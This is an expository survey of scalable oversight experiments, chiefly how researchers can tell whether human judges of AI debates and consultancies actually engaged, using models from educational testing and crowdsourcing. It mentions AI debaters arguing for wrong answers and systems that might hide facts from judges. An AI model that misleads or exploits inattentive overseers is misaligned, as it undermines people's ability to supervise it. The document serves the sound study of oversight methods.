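# Measuring Whether Human Judges Engaged in Scalable Oversight Experiments

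## What oversight experiments ask of human judges

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research that looks for ways to let people judge AI work that they could not reliably judge unaided. It is needed because developers train AI systems using people's ratings of their answers, which pushes the systems towards whatever earns high ratings. This fails when raters can no longer tell a right answer from one that only looks right. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

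Researchers have proposed procedures, called protocols, for giving a human judge enough help to decide well. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production, so evidence of how people perform with them comes from experiments. The experimenters need a task where they know the right answer and the judge does not. In a design called sandwiching, Bowman and colleagues pick a task that an AI system does better than an ordinary participant but worse than an expert, then check the results with an expert or an answer key. Other groups hide something from the judge, usually the text that the question is about.

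### One trial

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes a trial of this second kind. The question was who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters of a science-fiction story. Stories in the collection run to about 5,000 words, and the judge could not read this one. In both answers, Teena is the friend and neighbour of a boy called Eddie and goes on a hike with him. In answer A, they prospect for uranium, find nothing and have lunch. In answer B, Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

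Two AI debaters had the full story, and each argued for one answer over three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. Software marked every quotation that matched the story word for word. Debater B quoted Eddie explaining isotopes. Debater A replied that this conversation takes place after the hike, at dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. In the last round, Debater B called the timing a distraction and said that Teena keeps learning throughout the story. The judge wrote that the isotope conversation seemed to take place at dinner, and gave answer A, which was correct, a probability of 85%.

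To reach 85% for A, the judge had to notice that the answers differ on one point, find the relevant passages, and see that a genuine quotation can come from the wrong scene. Very little of this work shows in the data, because someone who read nothing and dragged the slider to 85% for A would have recorded the same number.

### The protocols and how researchers score them

The Teena trial is a debate: two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. In consultancy a single AI adviser argues for one answer while the judge questions it. The researchers usually choose the adviser's side at random, so that it is right half the time; in the variant called open consultancy the adviser argues for whichever answer it favours. In critique, an AI system points out flaws in a piece of AI work and the judge uses its comments to rate the work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in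 *Human-AI Complementarity*, treat this as one form of "rater assistance". In open conversation, the method Bowman and colleagues tested, the judge chats in any way they like with an assistant that makes frequent mistakes. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, add a useful baseline in which the judge answers outright with no AI help. (Their judges were themselves AI models, standing in for people.)

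The main score is judge accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge chooses the right answer. To interpret it, researchers compare it with the accuracy of people who see only the question and the two answers, people who can read the whole text, or people using a different protocol. Khan and colleagues found that human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, against 60% for people with no help. From this they concluded that debate can let non-experts supervise better-informed AI systems.

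Many experiments also collect a probability, as the Teena trial did. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, score each judge by

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally puts on the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. With no extra rounds, 85% on the right answer earns about −0.23 and a coin flip earns −1. For a judge at 85%, one more round has to lift that figure to about 88% merely to pay for itself. The penalty stands in for the limited time of a real supervisor. It also makes early stopping sensible up to a point, which blurs the line between economy and giving up.

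All of these comparisons assume that the judge tried. Bowman and colleagues include this assumption in the sandwiching design, where the non-experts lack some skill or knowledge but understand the task and want to do it properly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) identifies a related assumption, that when a protocol divides a problem into pieces, one person can give a clear and correct judgement on each piece. Either assumption can fail with real participants.

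### Three readings of a null result

Judges who see a debate may do no better than judges who do not for several reasons. The protocol may not help, because a false case can be made to sound as good as a true one. A researcher who believes this will drop the protocol. The cases may instead have been too hard. If Debater A had never found the dinner scene, for example, even the most careful judge would have had little evidence to use. That is a reason to change the questions or improve the debaters. Or the judges may not have tried, and clicked an answer after glancing at the opening argument, which is a reason to change the judges, their pay or the length of the task.

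Poor effort can also reduce the measured benefit without eliminating it. If half the decisions in both groups are guesses, a protocol that adds 20 percentage points of accuracy for people who try will appear to add 10, which may be hard to detect in a small experiment.

One null result shows how hard it is to separate the possible explanations. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave online workers 90 seconds with a long story and one argument for each answer, and the arguments did not improve accuracy. The format may have been at fault, since neither side could rebut the other, or the time limit may have made the questions too hard. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the workers also said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them. Most workers passed the easy test cases mixed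 in with the questions, which is evidence against simple carelessness, but passing an easy case is weak evidence that someone weighed two competing arguments on a hard one.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the same group tried again with rebuttals, a five-minute limit and only the better half of a pool of judges. The arguments still did not help, so haste and careless judges seem less likely as explanations. But the judges could also consult the story itself, so the arguments may have had little to add.

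Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, give a similar list of possible reasons why AI-written research tips failed to help people check an AI system's answers. The tips may have added mental load, many of them were poor, and the subjects (surgery, law and the constructed language Lojban) were difficult. The researchers also list uneven motivation as a limitation of the study. Their data do not show which of these mattered most.

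### Why a positive result is ambiguous too

In the Teena debate, the judge learned about the line from the dinner scene, which a lone adviser for answer B would have had every reason to leave out. Debate is meant to work this way, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But Debater A's reply also pointed the judge to the one detail that mattered, and an argument between two parties may simply hold a reader's attention better than a monologue. Michael and colleagues themselves suggest that debate could help "amplify supervisor attentiveness". In the newest experiment with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) told debaters to keep each turn within 100 words to maintain attention. This is good design, and it makes holding the judge's attention part of the format.

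Even if the only goal is better decisions, the mechanism behind a result affects what we can predict from it. If a protocol works by making people read more carefully, then higher pay or a plain instruction to check where each quotation comes from might work as well for less money, and the protocol should help less when judges are already careful. If it works by bringing out facts that a dishonest system would hide, careful judges should benefit too.

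Gains can also come from judges who evaluate very little. Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with an AI assistant did better than either the assistant or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed those data and found that, on exam-style questions, participants were right less often when the conversation went beyond a single turn. They suggest that participants may have followed a simple strategy of answering themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the assistant's. That strategy would raise accuracy even if no one noticed any of the assistant's errors. The analysis is exploratory, and long conversations may partly reflect hard questions, but a higher score doesn't prove that judges scrutinized the answers more closely.

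### The basic terms

Telling these possibilities apart requires separate terms for what a judge did and how the judge scored. The examples below describe different hypothetical people judging the Teena question.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Whether the judge took in the material that the decision depends on | The judge registers that Teena's mother asks about radioisotopes at dinner |
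| Effort | How much mental work the judge put into the decision | The judge works out which scene each quotation comes from |
| Engagement | Attention and effort directed at the question the judge was asked, whatever the outcome | The judge compares the hike with the dinner, and still picks B |
| Difficulty | How hard a case is for a judge who is trying | Debater A never quotes the dinner scene, and a careful judge stays near 50% |
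| Confusion | Trying without understanding the task or the material | The judge reads closely but votes for the more eloquent debater, thinking that this is the task |
| Deference | Accepting the AI's answer without evaluating it | In a consultancy on the same question, the adviser backs B and the judge picks B |
| Satisficing | Giving an acceptable-looking answer while skipping the thinking that a good answer needs | The judge sees a quotation about isotopes in round one, picks B and writes "the text backs this up" |

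Engagement requires both attention and effort, and a judge can give one without the other. One judge may read every word but never ask which scene the isotopes belong to, while another may think hard about the first round but miss the second. Engagement is defined for each decision rather than each judge, because a judge may work hard on ten cases and put little effort into the next ten. The engagement rate, *e*, is therefore the share of decisions on which a judge engaged.

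None of this can be inferred from whether the judge's answer was right, because half of all blind guesses between two options are correct and engaged judges also make mistakes. Michael and colleagues reviewed the wrong verdicts in their experiment and tagged the causes. Some judges had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, which was the most common judge error in debates. Others had stopped after one round or misread the question, and a few debates would have been hard for even an attentive reader to follow. These tags correspond roughly to inattention, satisficing, confusion and difficulty. But the team tagged only the errors, so the count omits judges who skimmed and happened to answer correctly.

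### What invites judges to disengage

Much of the risk comes from the ordinary conditions of these experiments. Online workers paid per case earn more per hour by deciding faster. In their single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues tried to counter this with a low fee of 15 cents and a bonus of 40 cents for each right answer. Even so, a worker who flipped a coin would earn 35 cents per case on average, and one who was right 65% of the time would earn 41 cents. The extra six cents was a small reward for a minute or more of concentrated reading, so the researchers also had to deter guessing by barring workers who kept failing the easy test cases.

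Length has a similar effect. One of the stories takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, and researchers cap their transcripts partly because they don't expect paid judges to read several thousand words of argument carefully. Outside the laboratory there is no such cap. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that users who must approve one step after another stop looking at what they approve. Their position paper is about AI agents in everyday use, so it doesn't show how often this happens to judges in experiments. Experiments that use more realistic material will still face the problem.

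Judges may be most tempted to defer to an AI system that is usually right, because deferring usually gives them the right answer. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research showing that over-reliance often reflects a rational trade-off between the effort of checking and its likely benefit. In their own experiments, raters relied too heavily on an AI fact-checker when they could see its verdict and confidence, and less so when they saw only the evidence it had found. Recchia and colleagues told participants that their AI system was correct most of the time, and its direct answers were right on three questions out of four. Participants spent about seven minutes on each question and reached 71% accuracy, whereas adopting the system's direct answer every time would have given them 75%. A judge who always defers to such a system can therefore still score reasonably well, while always deferring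 to a consultant whose side is picked at random would lower accuracy to 50% and make the deference easy to detect.

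## Separating attention from ability and difficulty

A judge's score depends both on how often the judge engaged and on how well the judge does when engaged. The simplest way to write this down divides decisions into two kinds:

accuracy = *e*·*p* + (1 − *e*)·*g*

Here *e* is the engagement rate, *p* is accuracy on the decisions where judges engaged, and *g* is accuracy on the rest. The value of *p* rises with the judge's ability and falls with the difficulty of the case. For judges who guess blindly between two answers, *g* is 0.5.

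The formula comes from educational testing, where students with nothing to gain from a good result sometimes click through the questions. *Modeling Test-Taking Non-effort in MIRT Models* describes an early version by Wise and DeMars, who sorted answers by response time. If a student spends longer than a set time on a question, the chance of a right answer rises with the student's ability. Below that time, it is one divided by the number of options. Welling, Gnambs and Carstensen (2023), in *Identifying Disengaged Responding in Multiple-Choice Items*, instead give each answer a probability of being engaged, which corresponds to *e*. For engaged answers they use a standard formula called the Rasch model:

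*p* = exp(θ − β) / (1 + exp(θ − β))

where θ is the student's ability and β is the question's difficulty. Test designers can estimate the two separately because many students answer many of the same questions. Recchia and colleagues gave each judge in their first study four questions, which is far too few to estimate a person's ability. In most oversight experiments *p* is therefore a single average over judges and cases.

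The formula also treats engagement as all or nothing, although a judge may read two rounds of a debate carefully and skim the third.

### What one accuracy figure leaves open

Suppose judges choosing between two answers get 52 of 80 decisions right, or 65%. At least three different experiments could produce that score.

| Engagement rate | Engaged decisions | Guesses | Accuracy when engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
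| 1 | 52 right out of 80 | None | 65% |
| 0.5 | 32 right out of 40 | 20 right out of 40 | 80% |
| 0.375 | 27 right out of 30 | 25 right out of 50 | 90% |

If everyone engaged, the cases were hard or the protocol gave little help. If judges engaged with only three decisions in eight, the protocol worked very well for those who used it. Collecting more decisions would make the 65% more precise but would not help anyone choose between the rows.

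The score does set a minimum for engagement. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, judges who score 65% and guess blindly when they don't engage must have engaged on at least 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 30% of decisions. At the 88% that Khan and colleagues recorded with debate, the minimum would be 76%. Higher scores therefore rule out more disengagement, as long as *g* really is 0.5.

### How disengagement distorts a comparison

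Guessing lowers a protocol's measured accuracy by (1 − *e*)(*p* − *g*), where *e* is the share of decisions on which judges engage, *p* is their accuracy when engaged, and *g* is their accuracy when guessing. At the same engagement rate, the better protocol therefore loses more. Suppose engaged judges are right 60% of the time with one protocol and 80% with another, and judges in both groups engage on 60% of decisions. The first group scores 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 56%, and the second scores 68%. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 12, and an experiment would need about three times as many decisions to detect it equally reliably.

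Unequal engagement can create a gap between equally good protocols. If engaged judges are right 80% of the time with either protocol, but engage on 90% of decisions with one and 50% with the other, the groups score 77% and 65%, again a gap of 12 points. Unequal engagement can also make the better protocol score lower. A protocol with *p* = 0.90 and *e* = 0.5 scores 70%, while one with *p* = 0.75 and *e* = 0.9 scores 72.5%.

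Assigning judges to protocols at random does not prevent this. It makes the groups alike at the start, but a protocol's length and format can then change how much judges engage. Someone who only wants to know how well ordinary judges decide with each protocol can use the 77% and 65% as they are, but those figures would mislead someone who wants to know how the protocol affects a careful judge's decisions.

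*Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing in Plausible Values* (Welling, Zink and Gnambs, 2026) cites research on PISA, an international school test for teenagers, in which boys guessed rapidly more often than girls of the same ability. Correcting for rapid guessing shifted the gender gap in the boys' favour by up to 0.36 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.40 in science.

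### When not trying beats trying

So far *g* has been 0.5, but a disengaged judge may defer to the AI instead of guessing, which makes *g* the AI's accuracy. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time and engaged judges are right 70% of the time, close to what Recchia and colleagues observed. A group that always engages scores 70%, one that engages half the time scores 72.5%, and one that never engages scores 75%. Using accuracy to measure effort would rank these groups in reverse order.

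Whether deferring to the AI improves accuracy depends on which cases the researchers choose. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time and the AI was right 87.7% of the time, so copying the AI would have raised a rater's accuracy by more than 12 points. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, so copying the AI would have lowered accuracy by about 11 points. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, accordingly does not count good results as appropriate reliance when users merely comply with an accurate system.

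A useful first step is to score the cases where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong. A judge who always defers gets 100% of the first group and none of the second. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, did this with questions on which an AI model had low confidence. They showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points, not statistically significant, where it was wrong. They conclude that people mostly gained by adopting correct suggestions and rarely by catching errors. This split doesn't measure engagement, because someone who weighed both suggestions carefully would also adopt the correct ones more often.

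Researchers can learn more by asking for the judge's own answer before showing the AI's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. Limiting the measure to disagreements matters because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, researchers can't infer reliance when the two answers already agree.

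Suppose two judges each disagree with the AI on 40 two-answer cases, and the AI is right on 30 of them. Both judges switch to the AI's answer 30 times, so they rely on it equally. One switches on the 30 cases where the AI is right and answers all 40 correctly, while the other switches at random and answers 25 correctly on average. Guo and colleagues call the second judge's shortfall discrimination loss, the loss from failing to tell when the AI is more likely to be right than the judge. They distinguish it from reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely.

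Neither kind of loss measures engagement. The judge who switched at random may have been careless, or may have tried hard and found no basis for deciding. Under these definitions, a judge who switches on all 40 cases has no discrimination loss, because nobody who always follows the AI could do better, so the whole shortfall counts as reliance loss. Asking for a first answer also changes the task. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which having to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance, so judges measured this way may defer less than they otherwise would.

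### When trying makes judges worse

Engaged judges can also score below chance. Suppose a misleading argument persuades most people who follow it, so that *p* = 0.30. Judges who engage on 80% of such cases and guess on the rest score 34%, while judges who engage on only 40% score 42%. Guessing on every case would score 50%. The effects of good and bad arguments can also cancel out. Judges who engage on every case but are right 80% of the time on half of them and 20% on the other half score 50%, the same as people who read nothing.

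Some evidence suggests that effort can mislead judges. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues asked participants to spend about 20 minutes researching each question online after reading the AI's answer. Afterward, participants were more confident in that answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. Jain and colleagues found that in cases where the AI was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did worse than unassisted raters. The reasoning may have persuaded them, or they may have copied the verdict without reading the reasoning.

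On two-answer cases, a score reliably below 50% can't be explained by blind guessing alone, because the judges must have taken something from the material. They may still have deferred to the AI, if it was wrong on those cases. Analysts who borrow a formula from educational testing should check whether it allows for misled judges. The version in *Modeling Test-Taking Non-effort in MIRT Models* puts a lower limit on an engaged test-taker's chance of answering correctly, to allow for lucky guesses. Setting that limit at 50% assumes that no engaged judge is ever misled.

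### Estimating a hidden level of attentiveness

Companies that pay people to rate AI outputs face the same problem, and researchers have built statistical models to estimate how attentive each rater is. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models raters who pick the better of two AI responses. On each pair, a rater either commits, preferring the first response with the same probability as the wider population, or picks at random. The probability of committing, η, is the same for every pair, so it plays the role of *e*.

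One way to estimate η is to have an expert rate the same pairs. The expert and the rater then agree with probability

(1 + *c̄*η) / 2

where *c̄* describes how strongly a committed rater's preferences match the expert's. It is 1 if both always favour the same response and 0 if the pairs are toss-ups. If they agree on 70% of pairs, a *c̄* of 0.5 implies that η is 0.8, while a *c̄* of 0.4 implies that the rater committed every time. The estimate is therefore only as good as the researcher's knowledge of *c̄*.

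An oversight experiment usually has an answer key, which can replace the expert. In that case *c̄* equals 2*p* − 1, and the formula reduces to *e*·*p* + (1 − *e*)/2. The researcher can therefore estimate engagement by checking judges against the right answers only if they already know how accurate an engaged judge would be.

Even with that knowledge, the checks need a lot of data. Under deliberately optimistic assumptions, Liu and colleagues calculated the minimum number of expert-checked ratings needed to separate good raters from poor ones. For three of four real datasets, the minimum was between 100 and 500 ratings per person, because so many pairs were close calls.

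Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, try to do without expert checks on each user. Their setting is a chatbot that occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is better. They propose taking the responses from two different AI models, one stronger than the other. The probability that user *j* prefers model A is

1/2 + η*ⱼ*(μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer model A. If μ is 0.8, a user who picks A 80% of the time looks attentive and one who picks it 50% of the time looks like a coin flipper.

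They fit this model with expectation-maximization, which starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among users and uses each user's choices to calculate how attentive that user probably is. It then uses these results to revise the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize. With enough users and choices, and under certain conditions, the estimates approach the true values.

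The central condition is that μ is known and the same for everyone. Cai and Li show that without it, their model has the same ambiguity as the 65% score above. A fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 picks model A 60% of the time, and so does a user with μ = 1 and an attentiveness of 0.2. They suggest having experts rate a few dozen pairs to estimate μ, or ruling out implausible values in advance.

The method also fails when μ is close to 0.5, as the researchers' simulations confirm. The simulated users either followed a scoring program or flipped a coin. When the two models were equally good, the researchers kept the users whom the method rated most attentive and trained an AI system on their choices. The trained system beat the original 59% of the time, no better than without filtering. Filtering by the users' true attentiveness raised this to 67%. Likewise, if engaged judges in an oversight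 experiment are near chance, researchers cannot distinguish them from guessers by their answers alone. The simulations also provide little evidence about real people, because the simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes.

A third approach compares people who judge the same cases. In the widely used Dawid–Skene model, each person has their own pattern of errors, and a person who often agrees with other reliable people gets a high reliability score. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) cites a proof that the data can determine these scores in the simplest case, where each person has a single accuracy rate and everyone judges every case. But the scores reflect both engagement and skill, so a careful judge of limited ability can get the same score as a highly skilled one who often guesses.

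The model's key assumption, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), is that people's answers are independent once the truth is fixed. Deference violates this assumption because people who copy the same AI make the same mistakes. Their agreement then makes them look reliable.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* by replacing some workers in real datasets with simulated cheats, including some who copied GPT-4. In a dataset of preferences between AI answers, the standard method ranked a genuine worker above a cheat 68% of the time on average, where chance would be 50%. Their own method did so 85% of the time. It groups cases on which the AI gave the same answer, then checks whether two workers agree more often about the same case than across different cases in the group. Workers who copy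 the AI give one answer throughout the group, so they show no extra agreement.

This method suits oversight experiments because the researchers already have the AI answers that the judges saw. However, a judge who evaluates every case carefully and agrees with the AI each time gets the same score as one who copies its answers.

### If attentiveness varies with difficulty

Liu and colleagues assume that a rater is equally likely to commit on every pair, and Cai and Li assume that a user's attentiveness stays constant. Cai and Li doubt their own assumption, because users may read long, detailed responses less carefully. In school tests, attentiveness generally varies. According to Welling and colleagues' 2026 paper, students make rapid guesses more often on hard questions, and weaker students guess more than stronger ones.

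Suppose half the cases in an experiment are easy, with *p* = 0.90, and half are hard, with *p* = 0.60. Judges engage on 90% of the easy cases but only 30% of the hard ones, an average of 60%. They score 86% on the easy cases, 53% on the hard ones and 69.5% overall. A researcher who knows that engaged accuracy averages 75%, and who assumes constant engagement, will calculate engagement as (0.695 − 0.5) / (0.75 − 0.5), or 78%.

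This error also distorts the assessment of the protocol. If the researcher estimates engagement from the easy cases alone and applies the resulting 90% to the hard ones, the estimated accuracy of engaged judges on the hard cases is about 53%, when it was actually 60%. The protocol then appears almost useless where help is most needed. Engagement might also rise with difficulty, if hard cases are more interesting, and then the overall estimate would be too low.

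More flexible models let engagement vary from case to case, but their estimates of engagement may partly reflect ability. Welling, Gnambs and Carstensen fitted one to a reading test taken by 1,932 German university students. The answers it classed as disengaged were right less often than chance, and some were slow. Blind guessers should score at chance, so these answers probably included some from students who had tried and failed. Each student's response-time threshold for counting as engaged also correlated almost perfectly with their reading proficiency.

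### What could identify the engagement rate

Researchers need information beyond ordinary scores to separate attention from ability and difficulty. The most direct source is a set of cases with known answers that an engaged judge would almost never get wrong, so that *p*, an engaged judge's accuracy, is close to 1. If judges get 90% of such two-answer cases right and guess when they are not engaged, then *e*, the share of cases on which they engage, is 0.8. This estimate applies only to cases that look equally easy.

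Repeating cases avoids the need to know *p*. Liu and colleagues show the same pair to a rater twice and model the chance of a matching answer as

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for committed raters who change their minds. In their calculations this needs fewer checks than an expert does, especially when the pairs are close calls. But 90% agreement implies an η of 0.8 if δ is zero and an η of 1 if δ is 0.2. The formula also assumes that disengaged raters flip a fresh coin each time. A judge who always accepts the AI's answer will give the same verdict twice and look perfectly engaged. Shuffling the order of the answers would catch people who always click the first one, but it would not catch deference. Judges may also remember a case from the first time, particularly if it took 20 minutes.

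Process data, which record what judges did before they answered, can distinguish between two judges who gave the same answer. In the German reading test, Welling and colleagues considered response time along with whether people went back to the text, revisited a question or changed an answer. Going back to the text helped predict engagement, but the researchers found no systematic change in which answers the model classed as engaged. Researchers also have to link actions to engagement, and a model that learns this link from right and wrong answers can again mistake ability for effort.

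Finally, researchers can change judges' effort, for instance by paying bonuses. Suppose a bonus raises accuracy on two-answer cases from 62% to 71%, and does so only by increasing the share of decisions in which judges engage. The margin over chance has grown from 12 points to 21, so that share must have grown by the same factor of 1.75. Since it cannot exceed 100% with the bonus, it was at most 57% without it.

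## What published oversight experiments recorded about their judges

Researchers running oversight experiments have rarely tried to measure engagement, but their methods sections and appendices contain much indirect evidence of it. Most researchers describe how they chose and paid their judges. Some tested judges during the task, and a few kept records detailed enough to show what a judge did on a single case.

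### Screening before the task

For their single-turn debate study, Parrish and colleagues recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Applicants needed 5,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rating. They then took a reading test with five short passages and ten questions. Of the 400 people tested, 249 passed and 194 went on to judge. An earlier group, which tried out different time limits, took a harder test with a 3,500-word passage and 15 questions. Of the 140 people in that group who took the test, 77 passed, and 57 qualified after a second round of timed practice.

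A test like this shows that someone can read carefully for ten minutes when future work depends on it, but it is much weaker evidence of how carefully they will work on their hundredth case for 15 cents plus a possible bonus.

For the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues moved to Upwork, a freelancing site, and asked the 144 applicants for two short writing samples, including a persuasive story about their favourite fruit. They hired 32 people for a pilot and kept the 16 who scored best. Choosing judges by pilot score favours people who are able and willing, but it can't show that they kept trying afterwards. The paper reports no attention check in the main task.

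Bowman and colleagues instead removed the most accurate person from each of their two groups. They had hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and given five of them exam questions and the other five story questions. The two they removed had scored 84% and 89% without the AI's help, while the others in their groups averaged 57% and 49%. The sandwiching design gave a good reason for removing them, since the researchers thought the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading, though they couldn't fully rule out cheating. They also acknowledged that removing them makes it harder to observe cases where the assistant doesn't help.

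### Catch trials in the single-turn debate study

About one in ten of the judges' tasks in the single-turn study were catch trials, which were easy test cases. Parrish and colleagues made these by attaching an argument or quotation from a different question to the wrong answer, so that anyone reading in good faith would see it was off topic. For judges who saw only the story, the catch trials were questions they could answer by skimming or with a text search. Workers who had done at least five catch trials in one condition and got fewer than 60% of them right lost access to the work. Only 6.2% of workers lost access, and the median score among those who had done at least five was 88.9%.

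The rule was lenient. A judge who guessed every answer could submit about 50 before it applied, because it required five catch trials and only one task in ten was a catch trial. That judge then had an even chance of getting at least three out of five right and passing the first check, although later checks would catch more guessers. The median score of 88.9% is better evidence of engagement. If judges never fail a catch trial when engaged and guess when they aren't, that score implies engagement on about 78% of catch trials, or more if the 90-second limit caused some honest mistakes.

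The recorded times suggest that many judges didn't spend long on the arguments. The median time was 54 seconds for judges who saw the story with quotations, and 57 seconds for those who also saw the arguments. That three-second difference is much shorter than the roughly 45 seconds it would take to read two arguments of the maximum 500 characters each at an ordinary pace, though some judges may have read the arguments instead of searching the story.

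Superficial features also influenced the judges' choices. Each extra quotation attached to an answer made judges who saw the arguments about four percentage points more likely to pick it. They also slightly favoured longer arguments, although length did not predict which answer was right.

Other parts of the same record suggest that the arguments were unhelpful. In the follow-up survey, judges who said they read the quotations were more accurate than those who didn't, but judges who said they used the arguments did no better than those who ignored them. Judges who took longer on average were no more accurate. In the pilot, raising the limit from 60 seconds to 90 or 120 made almost no difference, and most judges in the main study submitted before their time ran out. Both findings make the time limit a less likely explanation for the null result.

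### Conversation logs and written reasons

Bowman and colleagues paid participants at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for accuracy, and set a five-minute limit only on the story questions. As evidence of effort, they offer their impression that all the participants "made a serious effort" and several pages of questions and comments from each person. In a group this small, this is a good sign of general commitment, but it doesn't show how much effort participants put into particular decisions.

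Everyone finished 100 questions with the AI before starting the questions without it. The researchers point out that any learning would therefore make the AI's benefit look smaller. Boredom would make it look larger by lowering the unassisted scores. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, so there is no sign that people flagged during that stage, but this doesn't show whether they flagged on the unassisted questions that followed.

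Recchia and colleagues also kept complete chat transcripts and looked at the conversations behind each answer. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. The gap was wider in a replication with a stronger AI, at 3.6 and 5.8 messages. In the original data, accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. It was lower when they had reset the chat at least once than when they had not, even though participants had recommended resetting as a way to cross-examine the assistant.

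On the story questions, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. Recchia and colleagues think this is because the answer-or-defer strategy did not help participants who had no time to read the story. On the exam questions, an analyst who discarded short chats as low effort would lose some of the most accurate decisions.

The debate experiments of 2023 and 2024 recorded other signs of engagement. Michael and colleagues counted how many extra rounds each judge requested, but they penalized extra rounds, so the count is a poor measure of effort. Their tags for the causes of wrong verdicts are more useful. In Khan and colleagues' Teena trial, the judge's written comment about the dinner scene shows that the judge took in a particular fact, though an equally careful reader might write much less.

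### Minimum standards for 192 judges

For their first study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and required an approval rating of at least 97%. They had planned to admit only people who had already taken a logical reasoning test, but so many dropped out that the researchers moved the tests to the end of the session.

Judges spent a median of 18 minutes on a tutorial, where they learned they could take more than ten minutes over a question if they were unsure. The tutorial included comprehension questions, one of which was about how long to spend on a difficult question, with four choices from ten seconds to thirty minutes. Each judge then answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. For each question, they gave a probability on their own, then chatted with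 GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and gave a second probability. Half of the judges also read the AI's arguments for both answers before the chat. Each judge earned £18.16 for the session.

Under two preregistered exclusion rules, the researchers replaced anyone who averaged less than two minutes a question or got more than three comprehension questions wrong. The time rule removes people who could hardly have read a legal problem and held a conversation about it, while the comprehension rule removes some people who were confused about the task. Neither rule would catch a judge who spends six minutes on a question, asks the AI for its answer and accepts it. Because the researchers replaced the people they removed, the total of 192 doesn't show how many failed. The time rule also depends on what judges did after the researchers assigned them to a protocol, which can bias comparisons between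 protocols.

Judges were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards, compared with 75% for the AI's direct answers. Those who had read arguments for both sides scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but the researchers detected no overall benefit from the arguments. In an exploratory analysis, judges who had read the arguments did better on the cases where the AI's direct answer was wrong.

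Judges relied on the AI but didn't simply copy it. On average, they moved towards the AI's direct answer by 1.51 in log-odds (the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), for a probability *p*) when that answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Part of this gap arose because the AI sometimes switched during the chat from its wrong answer to arguing for the right one.

The transcripts show how often that happened. The researchers read all 72 conversations in which the judge was right although the AI's direct answer had been wrong:

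| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The judge drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from the AI's replies, or both | 40 |
| The AI supported the right answer this time | 20 |
| The judge learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The judge apparently entered the opposite of the intended answer | 4 |
| The judge consulted an outside source, against the rules | 1 |
| The judge already knew the answer | 1 |

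Each judge had one question on which the AI's direct answer was wrong, for a total of 192 cases. The 40 conversations in the first row therefore show that judges really evaluated the AI's claims in at least 21% of these cases. The true share is probably higher, because this analysis left out judges who evaluated the claims and still got the answer wrong.

For their second study, the researchers wanted more committed judges. They chose 106 freelancers who had completed a miniature version of the task and whom a project manager or the lead researcher considered prompt, committed and cooperative. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 each, and recorded their screen during about 20 minutes of web research per question. The recordings could show directly whether a judge checked the AI's claims. The team used some recordings to train an AI model to imitate two top performers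 from a small group who had worked without AI help.
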